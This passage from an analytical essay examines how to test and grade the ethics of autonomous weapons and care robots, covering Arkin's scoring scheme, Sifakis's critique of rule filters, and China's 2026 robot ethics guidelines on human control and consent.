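| Component | Basis | When testers score it |
|---|---|---|
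| Ethical difficulty | The mission | Before simulation |
| Ethical capability | The weapon's specifications, design and test records | Before simulation |
| Ethical activity | The weapon's behaviour in simulated missions | During simulation |

The example mission, an attack on a convoy near a hospital, comes from the 2009 governor's tests. Software would generate many variants of this scene and record how the weapon identifies targets, interprets the context and decides whether to attack. This would clearly improve on testing two hand-picked scenarios.

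Arkin and colleagues label their graph "under development" and describe the scoring as initial. They report no grade for any weapon and give no formula for combining the three components. Without that formula, readers cannot tell whether impressive design documents could make up for poor behaviour in simulation.

The difficulty score may also be less informative than it appears, because a system that handles a hard case can fail an easier one, contrary to what testers often assume. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) cites simulations in which AI driving systems did this, for instance by failing after testers removed some of the surrounding obstacles. A weapon that spares the hospital in a crowded city might therefore still make a mistake in an open field, so testers would have to check the field too.

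### Can legality and ethical merit share a scale?

For each of the five principles, a weapon receives a whole number for compliance with the law of war and, where appropriate, letters for ethical merit beyond legal compliance. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters include A, for a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm further than the law requires, and B, for honourable conduct.

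The number and the letters are worth keeping apart because a lawful attack can still be wrong, and a drone could get every legal question right and still choose badly. Arkin and colleagues mention child soldiers, whom a soldier may legally shoot in self-defence if they are openly hostile, even when another course of action is available. They also note that lawful killing, with its collateral damage, may produce a new generation of enemies.

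Numbers above 1 blur this separation, however. The law of war sets a minimum, so it isn't obvious what complying 20% better would mean. If it means killing fewer civilians than the law allows, that already earns an A, and a weapon could receive credit for it twice. If it means making fewer illegal attacks, then a weapon graded 1 must make some, which is hard to reconcile with calling it compliant.

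Combining the two parts into one ranking is harder still. Let $n$ be the number and $M$ the set of letters. One grade is clearly at least as good as another if

$$n_1 \geq n_2 \quad \text{and} \quad M_1 \supseteq M_2$$

By this test, 2A is better than 1A, but neither 3 nor 1A is better than the other. A commander choosing between drones graded 3 and 1A would have to decide how much legal margin an A is worth. If the grades were combined into a single score, whoever designed the score would make that decision for her without her seeing it, just as an engineer decides for the regulator by ranking two rules that the regulator left unranked.

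Averaging scores over simulated missions could also hide a war crime. Suppose a drone scores 2 in 999 missions and 0 in one, because it attacks the hospital. Its average is 1.998, almost twice the score of a drone that meets only the legal minimum in every mission. Arkin and colleagues don't specify how to combine results across missions, but any method that lets good missions offset a war crime would be unacceptable.

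Legality therefore works better as a pass-or-fail requirement than as a quantity. A tester could report how often the weapon broke the law, reject it if that rate exceeded a very low limit, and describe its ethical merits separately. The report would be longer than a grade such as "2A", but a commander could see both the weapon's legal record and its ethical merits before approving it.

### Is a blocked action an ethical decision?

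All these tests assume that a robot that reliably follows good rules can be called ethical. Sifakis, a computer scientist who helped to invent model checking, disputes this in a September 2026 paper. He argues that observing what a system does can't generally establish the knowledge and reasoning behind it.

A car that runs a red light might not know the rule, or might know it and give priority to something else. Sifakis expresses the second case, for an agent $x$ and an action $a$, as

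$$\text{does}(x,a) \wedge \text{knows}(x, \neg\text{may}(x,a))$$

Here "knows" means only that the agent's knowledge base contains the statement. Both cars behave identically, so a tester has to inspect their knowledge bases to tell which one knowingly broke the rule.

A robot can behave well without recognising the rule it follows. Suppose a care home cuts the power to its robot's camera in every bathroom. The robot never films anyone there, but its controller may still send the command to film on every visit. Sifakis argues that when an external mechanism stops a system from acting, the system has not shown that it recognises the prohibition or has deliberated about it. He makes a similar point about self-driving cars in trolley problems, where every available path harms someone. An observer can judge the outcome in ethical terms, but the car may have followed a statistical association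 without recognising any dilemma.

How much this objection affects a robot with explicit rules depends on which parts count as the agent. In the rehabilitation robot, a separate server holds the rules and the planner only receives tasks. The planner alone knows nothing about consent, but the whole system knows by Sifakis's definition that the patient hasn't consented, because the server contains that statement. A BDI agent that compares plans using an ethical policy has an even better claim to knowledge, because its reasons are part of how it chooses. The objection applies most strongly to a filter around a learned controller.

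De Sanctis and colleagues write that their approach enables autonomous systems to "perform ethical decision-making". Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the rules more modestly, as a layer that constrains a robot's behaviour whatever method the robot uses to adapt. Their tests support this description, not the broader first one.

### The case for dependable constraint

A care home could reply that it never wanted a moral agent. A lock can protect a medicine cabinet without understanding theft. Similarly, if the robot reliably stays out of bathrooms while its camera is on, residents have the privacy they were promised. The home can test this behavior directly, but it would be much harder to test whether the robot understands why privacy matters.

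Sifakis accepts part of this reply. He agrees that hard constraints can help with safety, and he assigns responsibility for harm to the people and organisations that develop and operate the machine, much as IEEE 7007 does for systems that act alone. A robot with moral understanding would therefore not relieve its makers of blame. Dennis and Fisher suggest that, without an agreed theory of morality, software that compares ethical features can at best be expected to reach the right outcome most of the time. They also want people to be able to find out how it reached a decision. A driver may accept an odd route from a satnav without an explanation, but someone whose privacy a robot has violated will expect one.

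Most robots should be dependably constrained, but blocking one action at a time may not achieve this. Sifakis warns that a series of individually acceptable actions can still end in danger. The simulated robot, for example, moved to the far corner of its grid and then had no safe path to the human heading for the hole. Engineers therefore have to check whole plans against the rules and account for what other people might do in the meantime.

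Recognising a dilemma is also useful because no set of rules covers everything. Unlike a lock, a robot that detects a conflict or an unfamiliar situation can stop and call someone. A home could test this ability by mixing ordinary cases with ones that the rules handle badly, then counting how many of the bad ones the robot flags and how often it raises a false alarm. Sifakis would be right to say that passing wouldn't prove the robot understands ethics, but the robot could still call a nurse in time to help an injured patient.

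### What China asks of developers

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. The guidelines emphasize human control. 温 reported in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), an article for the news agency Xinhua, that developers should ensure people can supervise a robot, take over from it, and pause or stop it when necessary. The guidelines also set requirements for ethics review, informed consent, data protection and the ability to trace responsibility. A robot must be clearly marked as a robot and must not pass itself off as human, which addresses one of the everyday deceptions that Tolmeijer and colleagues found the law mostly doesn't cover.

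Developers of robots for children, older people or people with disabilities have to do a special risk assessment and guard against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. If a robot offers long-term companionship, they should assess whether users will become attached to it or find it hard to give up, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot to increase attachment or the time people spend with it.

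These demands call for different kinds of evidence. An auditor can check compliance with a ban on optimising for attachment by examining the goals used in training. Finding out whether residents become too attached anyway requires studying them, ideally for months. A stop button is easy to test, but supervision requires more. Li Tao of Nankai University, quoted in 刘 (2026), *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. A night nurse responsible for 40 residents may be unable to do this even with a stop button.

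For robots that keep learning, developers should define which decisions the robot may make alone and at which points a person has to confirm them. They should also keep records and repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an expansion of functions, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting. 刘 reports that a further ethics review may then be necessary. Repeating the assessment is a sensible way to keep the evidence up to date, but people may disagree about which updates are "major". A new rule file that lets the rehabilitation robot share health data with another group of people warrants a new assessment, even if the engineer considers the update minor.
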